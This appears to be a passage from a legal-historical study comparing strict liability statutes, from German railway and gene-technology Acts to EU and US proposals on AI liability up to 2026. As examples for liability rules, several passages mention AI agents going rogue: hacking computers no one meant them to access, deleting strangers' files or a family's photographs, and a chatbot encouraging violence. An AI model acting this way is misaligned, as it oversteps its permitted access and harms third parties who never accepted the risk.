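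It reasoned that, because science had not settled the long-term consequences of genetic engineering, the legislature had "a particular duty of care" and had to follow the constitutional mandate to protect natural resources for future generations. Organisms released into the environment may be impossible to recover, so the harm may be irreversible. Where scientists and the public disagree about a technology, parliament must have broad discretion to regulate it. Because of this uncertainty, parliament could adopt strict rules even though nobody had proved any harm.

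The court answered that an authorisation is a forecast and cannot rule out unforeseen effects. Authorisation exists to keep risks low in the public interest and does not release anyone from civil liability. This is hard to reconcile with the Nuremberg judgment on vaccines, in which the court treated an authorisation as settling the benefit-risk question, though the two courts applied different statutes.

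The court also considered a liability fund partly financed by the state, which would have burdened growers less. It held that a fund would not serve the Act's aims as well, because growers would no longer have a reason to take account of the losses they impose on others, and the public would be subsidising modified crops. Guinnane and Streb found the same weakness in the accident insurance associations. The seed industry had rejected a voluntary fund. The court also did not accept that a risk must be insurable before the law can impose liability for it.

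The judgment supports §§ 32 to 37 only indirectly, because the court didn't review them. The court described § 36a as a refinement of the ordinary law between neighbours, under which conventional farmers are also liable without fault, and expressly distinguished it from strict liability for a dangerous installation. Its reasoning about uncertainty is general enough to apply to both, but shows only that parliament is allowed to act before there is proof of harm, not that early strict liability is wise.

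### The Environmental Liability Act of 1990

The other liability statute of 1990 did follow an accident. On 1 November 1986 a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz burned near Basel, and the firefighting water washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish for hundreds of kilometres downstream. Germany had already imposed strict, uncapped liability for water pollution in an Act of 1957, but the fire created the political pressure to extend strict liability also to harm that travels through air and soil.

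The Act of December 1990 makes the operator of an installation liable if its effects on the environment kill or injure people or damage property. An annex lists 96 kinds of installation, including power stations, chemical works, waste plants and stores of dangerous substances, often with a minimum size. An operator can check in advance whether the Act applies, which was not possible under the famous definition of a railway. But the Act does not cover a plant just below the minimum size, however badly it pollutes.

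The law presumes that an installation caused the harm if it was capable of doing so. The operator can avoid the presumption by showing that the plant ran normally and complied with its permit, or that something else could also have caused the harm. The second exception can defeat many claims in an industrial district, although another listed plant does not count as "something else" merely because it could also have caused the harm. Victims can demand information from operators and authorities, and operators can demand it from victims.

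Force majeure is a defence, and liability is now capped at 85 million euros for personal injury and another 85 million for property damage. Operators of especially dangerous plants are supposed to hold cover, but the details again depend on a regulation that no government has issued either. Victims of a small, insolvent operator may therefore go uncompensated, as could people hit by a poor motorist before motor insurance became compulsory in 1939.

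## Attempts to legislate liability for AI, 2020 to 2026

Thirty years after the German statutes on gene technology and environmental damage, the European Parliament drafted a liability statute for artificial intelligence. The draft borrowed heavily from the older statutes, with a list of dangerous systems, liability caps and compulsory insurance, but it never became law. In 2024 the European Union instead expanded product liability, which still requires a defect. By autumn 2026 American legislators were also writing AI liability bills.

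### The Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can ask the European Commission to do so. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, the Parliament's resolution of 20 October 2020, made such a request and attached a complete draft regulation. The Parliament had raised the idea of "electronic personhood" for machines in 2017, but in 2020 it rejected legal personality for AI as unnecessary, because the harm AI systems cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. Christiane Wendehorst, in a chapter of *Responsible AI Liability Schemes* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues 2022), considers the 2020 text much more mature than its predecessor.

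The Parliament thought that existing law mostly worked. Victims could sue the producer of a defective system under product liability law, and a hacker under the ordinary fault rules. The gap was in claims against operators. A pedestrian injured by a cleaning robot in a public square has no contract with the robot's operator, and would struggle to prove fault when nobody can tell which code or input caused the accident.

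The European Parliament (2020) had published a first draft in April. In it, the rapporteur, the German member Axel Voss, compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car or a pet, on the grounds that both control something that endangers the public in a random and unpredictable way. The German motor car Act of 1909 rested on a similar idea, but its drafters had accident statistics and years of court rulings. In its October resolution, Parliament admitted that highly autonomous systems were still very rare and that the discussion was mostly about the future.

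The draft distinguished two kinds of operator. A frontend operator benefits from running the system and has some control over its risk, as a city would with its cleaning robots. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. If there were several operators, the victim could claim the whole amount from any of them, and the operators would then divide it according to how much control each had.

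The rules depended on whether the system was on a list of high-risk systems:

| | Listed high-risk systems | All other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict liability | Fault, which the law presumes |
| Main ways for the operator to escape | Force majeure | Force majeure or proof of due care |
| Cap | 2 million euros for death or injury, 1 million for property damage and certain economic losses | Left to national law |
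| Insurance | Compulsory | No duty |
| Time to sue for injury | 30 years | Left to national law |

Under both sets of rules, the victim's own carelessness reduced the damages, and any agreement that limited the victim's rights was void. The Parliament thus avoided the weakness of the Prussian railway Act, which for decades had let companies contract out of their liability.

For unlisted systems, an operator could usually disprove fault by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. The draft's recitals made this easier by treating the choice of a certified system as a careful choice. An operator that did all this would owe nothing if the system then caused harm in a way nobody could explain, even though the Parliament wanted to change the law mainly because it is difficult to explain what AI systems do.

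The draft did make operators of unlisted systems liable without fault in one case. If an outsider had tampered with the system and was untraceable or had no money, the operator had to pay, even if it had guarded the system carefully.

### The empty list

The draft's strict liability rules covered only the systems listed in its annex. In the adopted text, the annex contains only an ellipsis in square brackets, so the rules would not have applied to any system until the list was filled in.

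Voss's April draft had named five kinds of system:

- unmanned aircraft;
- vehicles at the two highest levels of automation;
- autonomous traffic management systems;
- autonomous robots, in the "assistance" sector;
- autonomous cleaning devices for public places.

Nearly all of the systems listed in the April annex are machines that move among people who have no connection with the operator, like the trains and cars covered by earlier statutes. A language model that answers questions or writes software is not listed, so even with the annex its operators would have faced only presumed fault.

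The October text let the Commission add systems to the list and remove them, with advice from national experts and interested groups. The Commission had to review the list at least every six months, and either the Parliament or the member states could block a change. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability similarly lets a committee add new kinds of installation. Updating a list this way is faster than passing a law. Germany had to wait for new legislation to deal with electric scooters, whereas the Commission could have listed a new kind of robot within about a year. But the Parliament left officials to decide which machines to cover, which is the most important political choice in such a statute.

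The draft's test for high-risk systems was also difficult to apply. A system was high-risk if its autonomous operation had significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Read literally, this leaves out dangers that are large but familiar. Motor cars injure people at a rate insurers can predict quite well, so they might not count as high-risk, even though they were the draft's own model for strict liability.

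The Parliament's recitals contrast people in a public square or a neighbouring house, whom nobody can identify in advance, with a hospital patient who has consented to surgery with an AI system. Older laws on ground damage from aircraft similarly protected people who had not chosen the risk.

The resolution said that the operator of a dangerous system the Commission had not yet assessed should be strictly liable if the system repeatedly caused serious harm. If the Commission later listed the system, the listing should apply retroactively from the first proven incident. This would protect early victims, but it would also make the operator strictly liable for accidents it had no duty to insure against at the time. The rule appears only in the resolution and not in the articles of the draft regulation, so it might well have been lost even if the Commission had copied the draft word for word.

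### Low caps and uncertain insurance

Under Article 5, the caps of 2 million and 1 million euros apply to the combined compensation of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. One of the recitals suggests a separate cap for each victim, because it explains the low ceiling by saying that it concerns harm to a single person.

Suppose an automated minibus injures eight people at a bus stop, and each loses 500,000 euros. Their losses total 4 million euros, twice the draft's limit of 2 million, so each person would receive 250,000. German law already allowed up to 10 million euros for such an accident while an automated driving function was in use. Because the draft was to override conflicting national rules on strict liability for AI, it could have reduced compensation for German crash victims.

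It is also unclear whether victims could have recovered more than the cap by proving fault, as they could under the German Act of 1909. The draft preserved claims under contracts and several kinds of law, including product liability and environmental protection, but did not mention ordinary fault claims against the operator.

In April, Voss had written that the insurance market would develop an adequate solution if new cover was needed. The European Parliament was more doubtful in the resolution it adopted in October. It noted that insurers lacked data on AI accidents, and thought that leaving compulsory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce uniform policies at disproportionately high prices. It kept the duty to insure and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better products.

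Both versions rejected a permanent compensation fund paid for by taxpayers, but the October text encouraged temporary funds for disasters whose costs far exceeded the caps and for harm from systems not yet on the list. Germany had set up such funds after thalidomide and after haemophiliacs were infected with HIV.

### Should the operator pay, or the producer?

Gerhard Wagner, the German tort scholar, objected mainly that the draft put the burden on operators although producers control how the system behaves. He argued that liability meant to prevent accidents should fall on whoever can prevent them. The keeper of an ordinary car decides who drives it and how well to maintain it, but the user of an autonomous system can do little besides choosing it, switching it on and installing updates.

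The draft covered backend operators, which continuously define a system's features. But a backend operator that also counted as the producer under the 1985 product liability directive was subject only to that directive. Because the backend operator is often the firm that made the system, this exception would have excluded many of the firms that mattered most. Zech, in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability for the operation*, also finds that the draft did not conclusively settle what manufacturers were responsible for.

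The exception would have had odd results. A producer that operated a listed system on its own would have been strictly liable. If it sold the same system to a transport company but kept running the software behind it, the transport company would have been strictly liable, while the victim could have recovered from the producer only by proving a defect.

Once the operator had paid the victim in full, it could also try to recover the money from the producer, but it too had to prove that the system was defective. If it could not, it bore the whole loss.

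A stronger defence of operator liability is that it gives manufacturers a financial reason to make safer products. Suppose two robots do the same work. The first costs 1,000 euros a year and causes accidents costing an average of 400 euros a year, while the second costs 1,200 and causes accidents costing 100. An operator who pays for the accidents will buy the second, because its total cost is 1,300 euros instead of 1,400. The maker of the first robot must then improve it or lose customers. This works only if buyers can compare accident records and choose among several suppliers. The utilities that bought the first nuclear reactors had few suppliers and almost no accident record to consult.

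Operators also control things that producers do not, such as whether a cleaning robot runs at rush hour. This is Shavell's point about activity levels. It applies less clearly to AI that a developer hosts and charges for per use, because a liable developer can add expected damages to the price of each use, and customers will then use the system less.

The victim may care most about having one obvious defendant. Wendehorst gives the example of a smart garden watering system that floods the premises. The fault could lie in the system itself, in a humidity sensor bought separately, or in another company's weather data. If the person who runs the system is strictly liable, the victim can leave the firms to find out which component failed. That doesn't answer Wagner's point about prevention, since a liable operator may have no way to make the components safer.

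His objection is stronger for software than for the machines on Voss's list. A city can fence off its cleaning robots or keep them away from schools, but a small business that uses a chatbot cannot retrain the model and may not know that the developer has changed it.

### The Commission's weaker proposal

The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's approach. On 28 September 2022 it proposed a revision of the product liability directive and an AI Liability Directive, the latter accompanied by its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022). The AI Liability Directive kept fault as the basis of liability and only made claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023), the stated aim was to give people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies.

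The proposal contained two main aids for victims. A court could order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing the damage, and if the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. The other aid was a presumption of causation, for which the victim generally had to establish three things:

1. The defendant had broken a legal duty of care meant to prevent this kind of damage.
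2. It was reasonably likely that this breach had influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
3. The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had led to the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach had caused the system's behaviour, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Suppose a company breaches its duty to follow safety instructions by sending out a delivery robot in heavy snow, and the robot hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian would have to prove that the company ignored the instructions, but would not have to explain how snow affects the robot's software. If the company had followed every instruction, the presumption would not help the pedestrian.

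The 2022 proposal was weaker than the Parliament's 2020 draft for both high-risk and other AI systems. For high-risk systems, it replaced strict liability with fault-based liability. For other systems, it required the victim to prove the breach of duty that the 2020 draft would have presumed. It also dropped the liability caps and compulsory insurance. The Commission promised only to review, five years after the directive took effect in national law, whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed.

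The proposal had few enthusiastic supporters. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that interest groups and academics questioned whether it would work, whether it fitted the planned AI Act and how it would interact with national law, and that some feared it would harm innovation. In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement. Voss, who was now steering the directive through the Parliament, opposed the withdrawal.

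The EU had already adopted a new product liability directive in October 2024, which contained rules on disclosure and presumptions. This made the remaining proposal easier to give up, since it offered victims little more than help with fault claims. But dropping it left victims without new help against careless deployers, who are not producers and so fall outside product liability.

### Bertolini's case for returning to strict liability

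In July 2025 the European Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study by the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini. Its historical chapter describes the course of European policy as "a great reversal". Bertolini recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator whom the victim could sue without having to identify who in the supply chain had caused the harm.

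A European Parliament study found both the new product liability directive and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive inadequate for the risks of high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. One practical argument for EU action is that national courts and legislatures will otherwise develop different rules for the same product, as France and Germany did for motor cars.

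Bertolini's proposal resembles the Parliament's 2020 draft, but it could avoid an empty annex by using the high-risk categories already defined in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 safety regulation. Those categories serve a different purpose, however. They include many systems that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, which can treat people unfairly without injuring anyone, whereas the older strict liability statutes mainly covered death, injury and property damage.

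The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately and does not classify them as high-risk merely because they are powerful. A liability statute tied to the high-risk categories would cover such a model when it was used to screen job applicants, but might not cover it when it deleted a stranger's files while working as a general office assistant.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 is the EU rule that will matter most in practice. It replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It contains no rules for operators as such. The manufacturer is normally liable, so on this point the law has moved towards Wagner's view.

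Lawyers had long disputed whether software alone was a product under the old directive. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or on a remote server. A developer whose model is a component of another firm's product can be liable together with that firm if the model makes the product defective. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the software makes the product defective.

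The victim must still show a defect, meaning that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts judging this must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, which is a useful addition but does not establish how safe an AI system has to be. Suppose a medical system misses one tumour in a hundred, while good doctors miss three. A patient whose tumour it misses may be unable to show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under true strict liability, the patient would only have to show that the system caused the harm.

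#### Easier proof

The directive eases proof in several ways. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The German Federal Court of Justice set a similarly low threshold for obtaining information from drug companies in March 2026.

The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.

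The directive also contains a broader presumption for technically complex cases. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, despite the disclosure of evidence, it is enough to show that the defect or the link is *likely*. For AI, this may be the directive's most important rule, because even the developer often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. How much it helps claimants will depend on what national judges regard as excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut this and the other presumptions.

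#### What the directive covers

The 1985 directive allowed member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products, and Germany set its cap at 85 million euros. The new directive removes this option and the 500-euro threshold for property damage, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. It does not require manufacturers to hold insurance, so a small software firm may be unable to pay victims who win claims against it.

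The directive protects only natural persons, and it excludes property and data that people use for professional purposes. If an AI agent wipes a family's photographs and a company's customer database, only the family can claim, although the company's loss may be far larger. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. Contracts and national law therefore still govern much of the damage that AI agents could do to businesses.

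#### The development-risk defence

Manufacturers keep the development-risk defence of the 1985 directive. The defence is a serious obstacle for people harmed by AI, since a model may develop harmful behaviour that no known test would have revealed.

The new directive narrows the defence slightly for products that the manufacturer continues to control. The relevant knowledge now includes what became available after release, while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A developer that hosts a model and keeps updating it therefore can't rely on the problem having been undetectable at launch if researchers later find a way to detect it. A manufacturer that sold a robot and no longer updates it has a better chance of using the defence successfully.

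Member states may exclude the defence for particular kinds of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. In principle, then, a state could make AI manufacturers pay for undiscoverable defects, as Germany did for medicines in 1976. Victims would still have to prove that the product was defective.

#### The German bill

The member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In December 2025, the German government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act to replace the Act of 1989. The bill expressly includes software and drops the 85-million-euro cap. Because the directive leaves states little freedom to depart from its text, Germany could not simply turn the new Act into strict liability for AI producers. But the German legislature remains free to pass a special statute on the liability of AI operators, as it did for railways and cars.

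### The American bills of autumn 2026

Accident law in the United States is mostly state law, and much of it comes from court decisions. In the autumn of 2026, however, members of Congress proposed federal rules on liability for AI agents. Calls to hold AI firms liable are not always calls for liability without fault.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The senators argued that the bill would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

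The main American hacking statute requires intentional access without permission, so it is hard to apply when an agent breaks into a computer and no human meant it to. A legislature could close this gap by treating the agent's act as the firm's own, which would come close to strict liability, or by punishing careless supervision, which would still require fault. The senators' stated goal is compatible with either approach. Criminal penalties also fit poorly with a no-fault statute, because criminal law normally requires some guilty state of mind. Whatever its standard, a hacking bill is much narrower than the European drafts of 2020 and 2022, since it would not cover an agent that gave dangerous medical advice.

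On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft on harm that AI agents cause, called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also says it aims to make damages easier to claim.

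The focus on third parties matters because they have no contract with the developer and never accepted its terms of use. The draft also targets the developer, whereas the European Parliament chose the operator. But a law can make suing easier without removing the requirement of fault, as the Commission's 2022 proposal would have done. The CLAIM Act's stated aim therefore does not show that it is a no-fault statute, and neither this aim nor that of the Hawley-Murphy bill implies a liability cap or a duty to insure.

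#### New Jersey's chatbot bill

The clearest American example of liability without fault is New Jersey's bill A5607, introduced on 5 October 2026. According to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026), the bill would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers responsible for ensuring that using one does not injure the user. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot.

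The bill covers general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and customer-service chatbots. It applies to developers and to businesses that make chatbots available to others, so a shop with a chatbot on its website could face the same standard as the company that trained the model. Making both liable answers Wagner's objection, but it exposes the shop to a risk it can do little to reduce.

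The duty is also narrow in that it concerns injury to a *user*, whereas most of the older European statutes gave particular protection to outsiders. If a chatbot encouraged someone to attack a neighbour, the duty would not obviously protect the neighbour.

Users could sue for their actual damages and legal costs, and each violation of the bill's specific requirements could bring a $5,000 civil penalty. Giella mentions neither a cap on damages nor a duty to insure. Without a cap, total liability for a chatbot with millions of users could become very large, and a small provider without insurance might be able to pay little of what it owed.

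Another bill in the same legislature, A5090, would impose higher penalties, $20,000 per violation, on AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but a company could defend itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts. This is closer to a fault rule with the burden of proof on the company.

A5607 passed its first committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and went to the Assembly's appropriations committee. Ross Barnes, a British AI consultant whom Giella quotes, expects other states to follow if one treats chatbots as products, because companies would build to the strictest standard. This may happen with design rules but is less likely with damages, since a company can pay more to injured users in New Jersey without changing what it owes elsewhere.

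#### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration also wants AI developers to bear financial responsibility, but does not think this requires a new statute. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm.

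This view has some merit. General liability rules apply to new machines without anyone having to define those machines, and they leave no empty annex for officials to fill. French courts handled motor accidents this way for decades.

The French courts could rely on a sentence in the civil code that did not mention fault, but American courts would have to decide whether a chatbot or an agent is a product, and if so, what counts as a defect. If they applied negligence instead, they would need a standard of care for training and testing models. Eastland reports that there are few precedents on the standard of care or on who is responsible for a rogue agent, and that some legal experts doubt whether current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is also unsettled whether users share responsibility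 for what they tell a model to do.

Courts can answer these questions over time, but only when victims pursue cases to judgment. Settlements set no precedent, and a developer with much to lose from an unfavourable ruling has good reason to settle. Courts also cannot require developers to buy insurance, so a victim's compensation would still depend on what the liable firm could pay.

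## When legislatures acted, when they declined, and why

For a century and a half, European legislatures decided separately for each technology whether existing liability law was good enough. The table shows the main statutes in their original form. The lag is the time from the technology's first practical use in the country to the statute, so it is only approximate for factories and medicines, which have no clear starting date.

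| Statute | Lag from first use | Disaster first? | Who paid | Losses covered | Defences | Cap | Compulsory cover | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, Prussia 1838 | None | No | Railway company | Injury, property | Victim's fault; unavoidable external event | None | No | Nothing, but contracts could exclude liability |
| Railways, Germany 1871 | 36 years | No | Company running the line | Injury | Victim's fault; force majeure | None | No | Property |
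| Work accidents, Germany 1884 | Decades | Mining disasters, 1867–69 | Employers' associations | Treatment, part of wages | Worker's intent | Fixed tariff | Yes | Farming and transport, at first |
| Work accidents, France 1898 | Decades | No | Employer | Part of wages | Worker's intent | Fixed tariff | No, but a guarantee fund | Most farm work |
| Motor cars, Germany 1909 | 23 years | No | Keeper | Injury, property | Unavoidable event | 50,000 marks per person | Only from 1939 | Passengers; vehicles up to 20 km/h |
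| Aircraft, Germany 1922 | 14 years | No | Operator | Injury, property | None listed | 2.5 million marks for injury | Yes | Nothing |
| Nuclear power, Germany 1959 and Paris Convention 1960 | 18 months before the first German power station | Windscale 1957, abroad | Operator | Injury, property | War; exceptional natural disaster (Convention) | 500 million marks (Germany) | Yes | Uranium mines; finished radioisotopes (Convention) |
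| Medicines, Germany 1976 | Decades | Thalidomide | Company that marketed the drug | Injury | Unknown danger is no defence | 500,000 marks per person | Yes | Known side effects of drugs that do more good than harm |
| Gene technology, Germany 1990 | About 17 years | No | Operator | Injury, property | None, not even force majeure | 160 million marks | On paper only | Approved products |
| Environmental damage, Germany 1990 | Decades | Fire near Basel, 1986 | Operator of a listed plant | Injury, property | Force majeure | 160 million marks each for injury and property | On paper only | Unlisted plants |

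Nearly all the statutes made the person running the activity pay, and all of them covered death and injury. Early railway law had no cap, but every German statute in the table from 1909 onwards had one. Those from 1922 onwards also called for compulsory financial cover, though no government ever put the 1990 duties into effect. Motorists were the main exception, going thirty years without a duty to insure.

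The statutes have less in common in their timing and defences. Only two, the Acts on medicines and environmental damage, were clearly responses to particular disasters. The accident insurance of 1884 and the motor car Act of 1909 followed years of ordinary accidents, while the statutes of 1838, 1922 and 1959 and the Gene Technology Act came before the country had much experience of harm from the technology. The defences also did not narrow steadily over time. The Environmental Liability Act of 1990 kept force majeure as a defence, although the aviation Act had left it out in 1922.

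The early statutes were all passed when the legislature was already writing the rules under which the technology could operate. Railway companies needed concessions and other people's land, aircraft needed the right to fly over it, and reactors and gene technology plants needed licences. Adding a liability rule to such an Act took little extra political effort, and the industry wanted the rest of the Act. Factories and motor cars were in use long before anyone proposed a liability statute, so reformers had to impose a new burden on existing businesses and owners. Whether the legislature was already writing such rules may explain the timing of the liability statutes better than the danger of the technology does.

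The table omits power lines and steamships. Germany added power lines to its liability Act only in the 1940s, about sixty years after the first public networks, and never added steamships.

### Three justifications

Brüggemeier finds that German-language writers have justified strict liability with the same three arguments since 1888, when the Austrian economist Victor Mataja published a book on the law of damages. They appear again in the official reasons for a German draft bill of December 1975:

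1. Society allows a dangerous technology because it is useful, so whoever runs it should guarantee other people against the harm.
2. An enterprise can spread the loss through insurance, prices and wages.
3. An enterprise can reduce the risk through control and precautions.

The first argument is a reason to make someone pay even if they did nothing wrong, and courts reasoned in the same way about railway sparks. Martín-Casals explains that landowners generally could not get an order to stop the trains because the state had authorised them. In 1886 the German Imperial Court found a railway free of fault but still awarded damages to a landowner, reasoning that an owner who could neither stop the trains nor claim damages would in effect be expropriated. The court repeated this in 1904, even though the new Civil Code did not provide for such damages. The argument is strongest for neighbours,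 who have no choice about the railway, and weaker for passengers, who buy a ticket.

Zech's *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* (2013) gives less weight to the second argument, loss spreading. Losses would also be spread if victims bought their own insurance or the state paid, but neither would put pressure on the operator to prevent accidents. The case for making the enterprise pay therefore depends largely on the third argument, prevention. Loss spreading also fitted the private motorist of 1909 badly, because he had no customers to pass the costs on to and insurance was voluntary.

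The third argument combines two claims in the reasons of 1975, that the operator controls the risk and that even the utmost care cannot prevent every injury. These are compatible because an operator can often reduce a danger without removing it. Zech adds that the state usually knows less about a complex technology than the firm using it. A court therefore can't work out how much care is worthwhile, but a firm that pays for all the harm has a reason to do so.

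Zech extends this to dangers that nobody has identified yet, because someone using a barely studied technology at least knows that it is barely studied and can delay or start small. He thinks known and unknown risks differ only in degree, by how confidently they can be estimated.

Zech mainly argues that whoever benefits from a technology should bear its risks. Critics point out that competitors may copy an innovation and take the profit, leaving the innovator with the liability. Zech answers that patents and copyright protect innovators against imitators, though not against rival products that do the same job differently. This is only partly convincing, because a patent does not let the innovator charge for benefits to people who never buy the product.

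All three traditional arguments apply to the hazards that German legislatures left out. A steamship company provided a useful service, could add expected damages to its fares and chose its own boilers. The same was true of electricity companies, and largely of the mines and factories not made strictly liable in 1871. Because the arguments would also cover horse-drawn coaches, German writers add that the danger must be "special". According to Zech, a danger can be special because accidents are frequent, as on the roads, or could be enormous, as with reactors, or because nobody can estimate the risk well, as with gene technology.

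That test does not help justify the exclusion of coaches, since coach accidents were frequent. It also does not distinguish a locomotive boiler from a ship's boiler. The justifications are good reasons for having a statute, but they do not predict which technologies will get one.

### Rival explanations

#### Danger and interest groups

The level of danger explains only some of the legislatures' decisions. It accounts for nuclear power and, reasonably well, for the workplace. It can't explain why Switzerland covered electricity in 1902 and Germany waited another four decades, or why the motor car Act exempted heavy lorries that kept to 20 km/h.

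Organised interests explain more. Strong groups usually influenced the terms of a statute more than whether it passed. Heavy industry kept strict liability out of mines and factories in 1871, and one of its leaders helped design the capped payments of 1884. Motorists got a wide defence in 1909, and nuclear suppliers got a complete exemption.

This explanation only partly fits the railways. Martín-Casals considers it an oversimplification to say that the law favoured whichever side had more power, landowners or railways. Courts in the same country often reached incompatible results in the same period, and he finds no sign that any of the solutions was meant to subsidise the new industry. Italian courts protected owners of burnt land for decades and then reversed themselves in 1915, without any comparable change in who owned the land.

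#### Difficulty of proof

Legislatures often acted when victims who might have had a good claim could not prove fault, as with injured factory workers in the 1870s, the thalidomide families, and people hit by a chauffeur whose employer had supervised him properly. The drafters of the Paris Convention also gave the difficulty of proving fault as one of their reasons for no-fault liability. That difficulty does not explain the Prussian Act of 1838, which came before anyone in Prussia had tried to prove fault against a railway, or why legislatures left out steamships, where fault was just as hard to prove.

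Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that four factors determine whether American accident law adopts strict liability, negligence or a no-fault scheme with limited damages. The factors are proof, how often a technology injures people, how severely it injures them, and how useful society considers it.

According to Gifford, railways moved American law away from strict liability. Locomotives caused far more severe injuries than people and animals had, so railways faced heavy total liability, and Americans considered them too useful to burden with it. Prussia also considered railways useful, but it made them strictly liable. The four factors describe what a legislature has to weigh, but evidently don't determine what it decides. Brüggemeier reports that even in the United States, many states passed special statutes from the middle of the nineteenth century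 that made railways liable without fault for fires started by sparks and for cattle they killed.

#### Insurance as cause and effect

Liability insurance hardly existed when the first German statutes were passed, so it cannot have caused them. Brüggemeier argues that the Act of 1871 helped to create it as a separate line of business, since railways and factories now had a liability worth insuring. Once firms could pass large losses to an insurer for a regular premium, judges and legislators in turn had less reason to fear that strict liability would ruin those firms.

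In 1866, sparks from a New York Central locomotive set fire to the railway's own woodpile, and the fire spread to a neighbour's house. The railway had been careless, but the New York Court of Appeals rejected the neighbour's claim because the damage was too remote. Brüggemeier suspects that the real reason was insurance, since homeowners could already insure against fire while liability insurance was unknown. He thinks that thirty years later the court would have asked which side could insure more easily. He also notes that the court overlooked a simple alternative, that the railway could recover the cost through its fares and freight charges.

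Insurance explains the caps of 1909, the nuclear limits and the drug insurers' pool well, but it explains less well why a statute exists at all. Germany imposed strict liability for gene technology when insurers had no claims data, and the Soviet Union imposed it for motor cars even though drivers could not insure against it.

#### Eckardt's economic account

A broader theory comes from the economist Martina Eckardt. Eckardt, in *Explaining Legal Change from an Evolutionary Economics Perspective*, starts from the losses that a new technology imposes on outsiders. People who have lost money have a reason to change the rules, either by suing or by lobbying. How strong that reason is depends on the total harm, which she links to the growth of the industry:

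total harm = number of machines in use × average harm per machine

Suppose 1,000 machines each cause harm of 100 a year, a total of 100,000. If the number of machines triples and better design halves the harm from each, the total rises to 150,000. If the number then grows to 3,600 and the harm from each falls to 30, the total drops to 108,000. Total harm therefore tends to rise while an industry grows quickly and to fall as it matures, and Eckardt expects the number of lawsuits to do the same.

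At first, judges decide similar accident cases differently because nobody has settled how the old rules apply. Their decisions gradually converge, and more victims settle out of court because they can predict the result. Groups that dislike the result then turn to the legislature. Early on, somebody has to persuade the public that the law should address the accidents, and politicians may take the lead instead of waiting for demands. Later, established groups bargain over the terms. Existing rules also limit the legislature's choice, because lawyers and officials prefer to adapt what they know.

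German workplace liability fits this sequence closely, as does liability for motor cars. In the workplace case, lawsuits under the Act of 1871 were disputed, workers and employers were dissatisfied, and the chancellor took up the issue. The preference for familiar rules explains why each statute borrowed from earlier ones. Eckardt's *The evolution of the German tort law in the 19th century* describes the process after 1838 as one of trial, error and imitation.

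Eckardt's theory, which links the statutes to the growth of the industry, does not easily explain those passed before any harm occurred. Nobody had lost money because of a Prussian railway in 1838 or a German power reactor in 1959. Eckardt could answer that politicians anticipated the losses, but if they can act at any stage, the industry's growth predicts much less.

In *Rechtspopulationen der Ökonomie*, a review of the book in which Eckardt developed the theory, Nau (2002) objects that not every industry goes through such a cycle. He also criticises her for leaving out social values, since people can come to judge the same harm differently. The French debate before 1898 supports him. Deputies came to see work accidents as a normal risk of industry instead of somebody's fault, and this did not require accidents to become more common.

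#### How many separate decisions?

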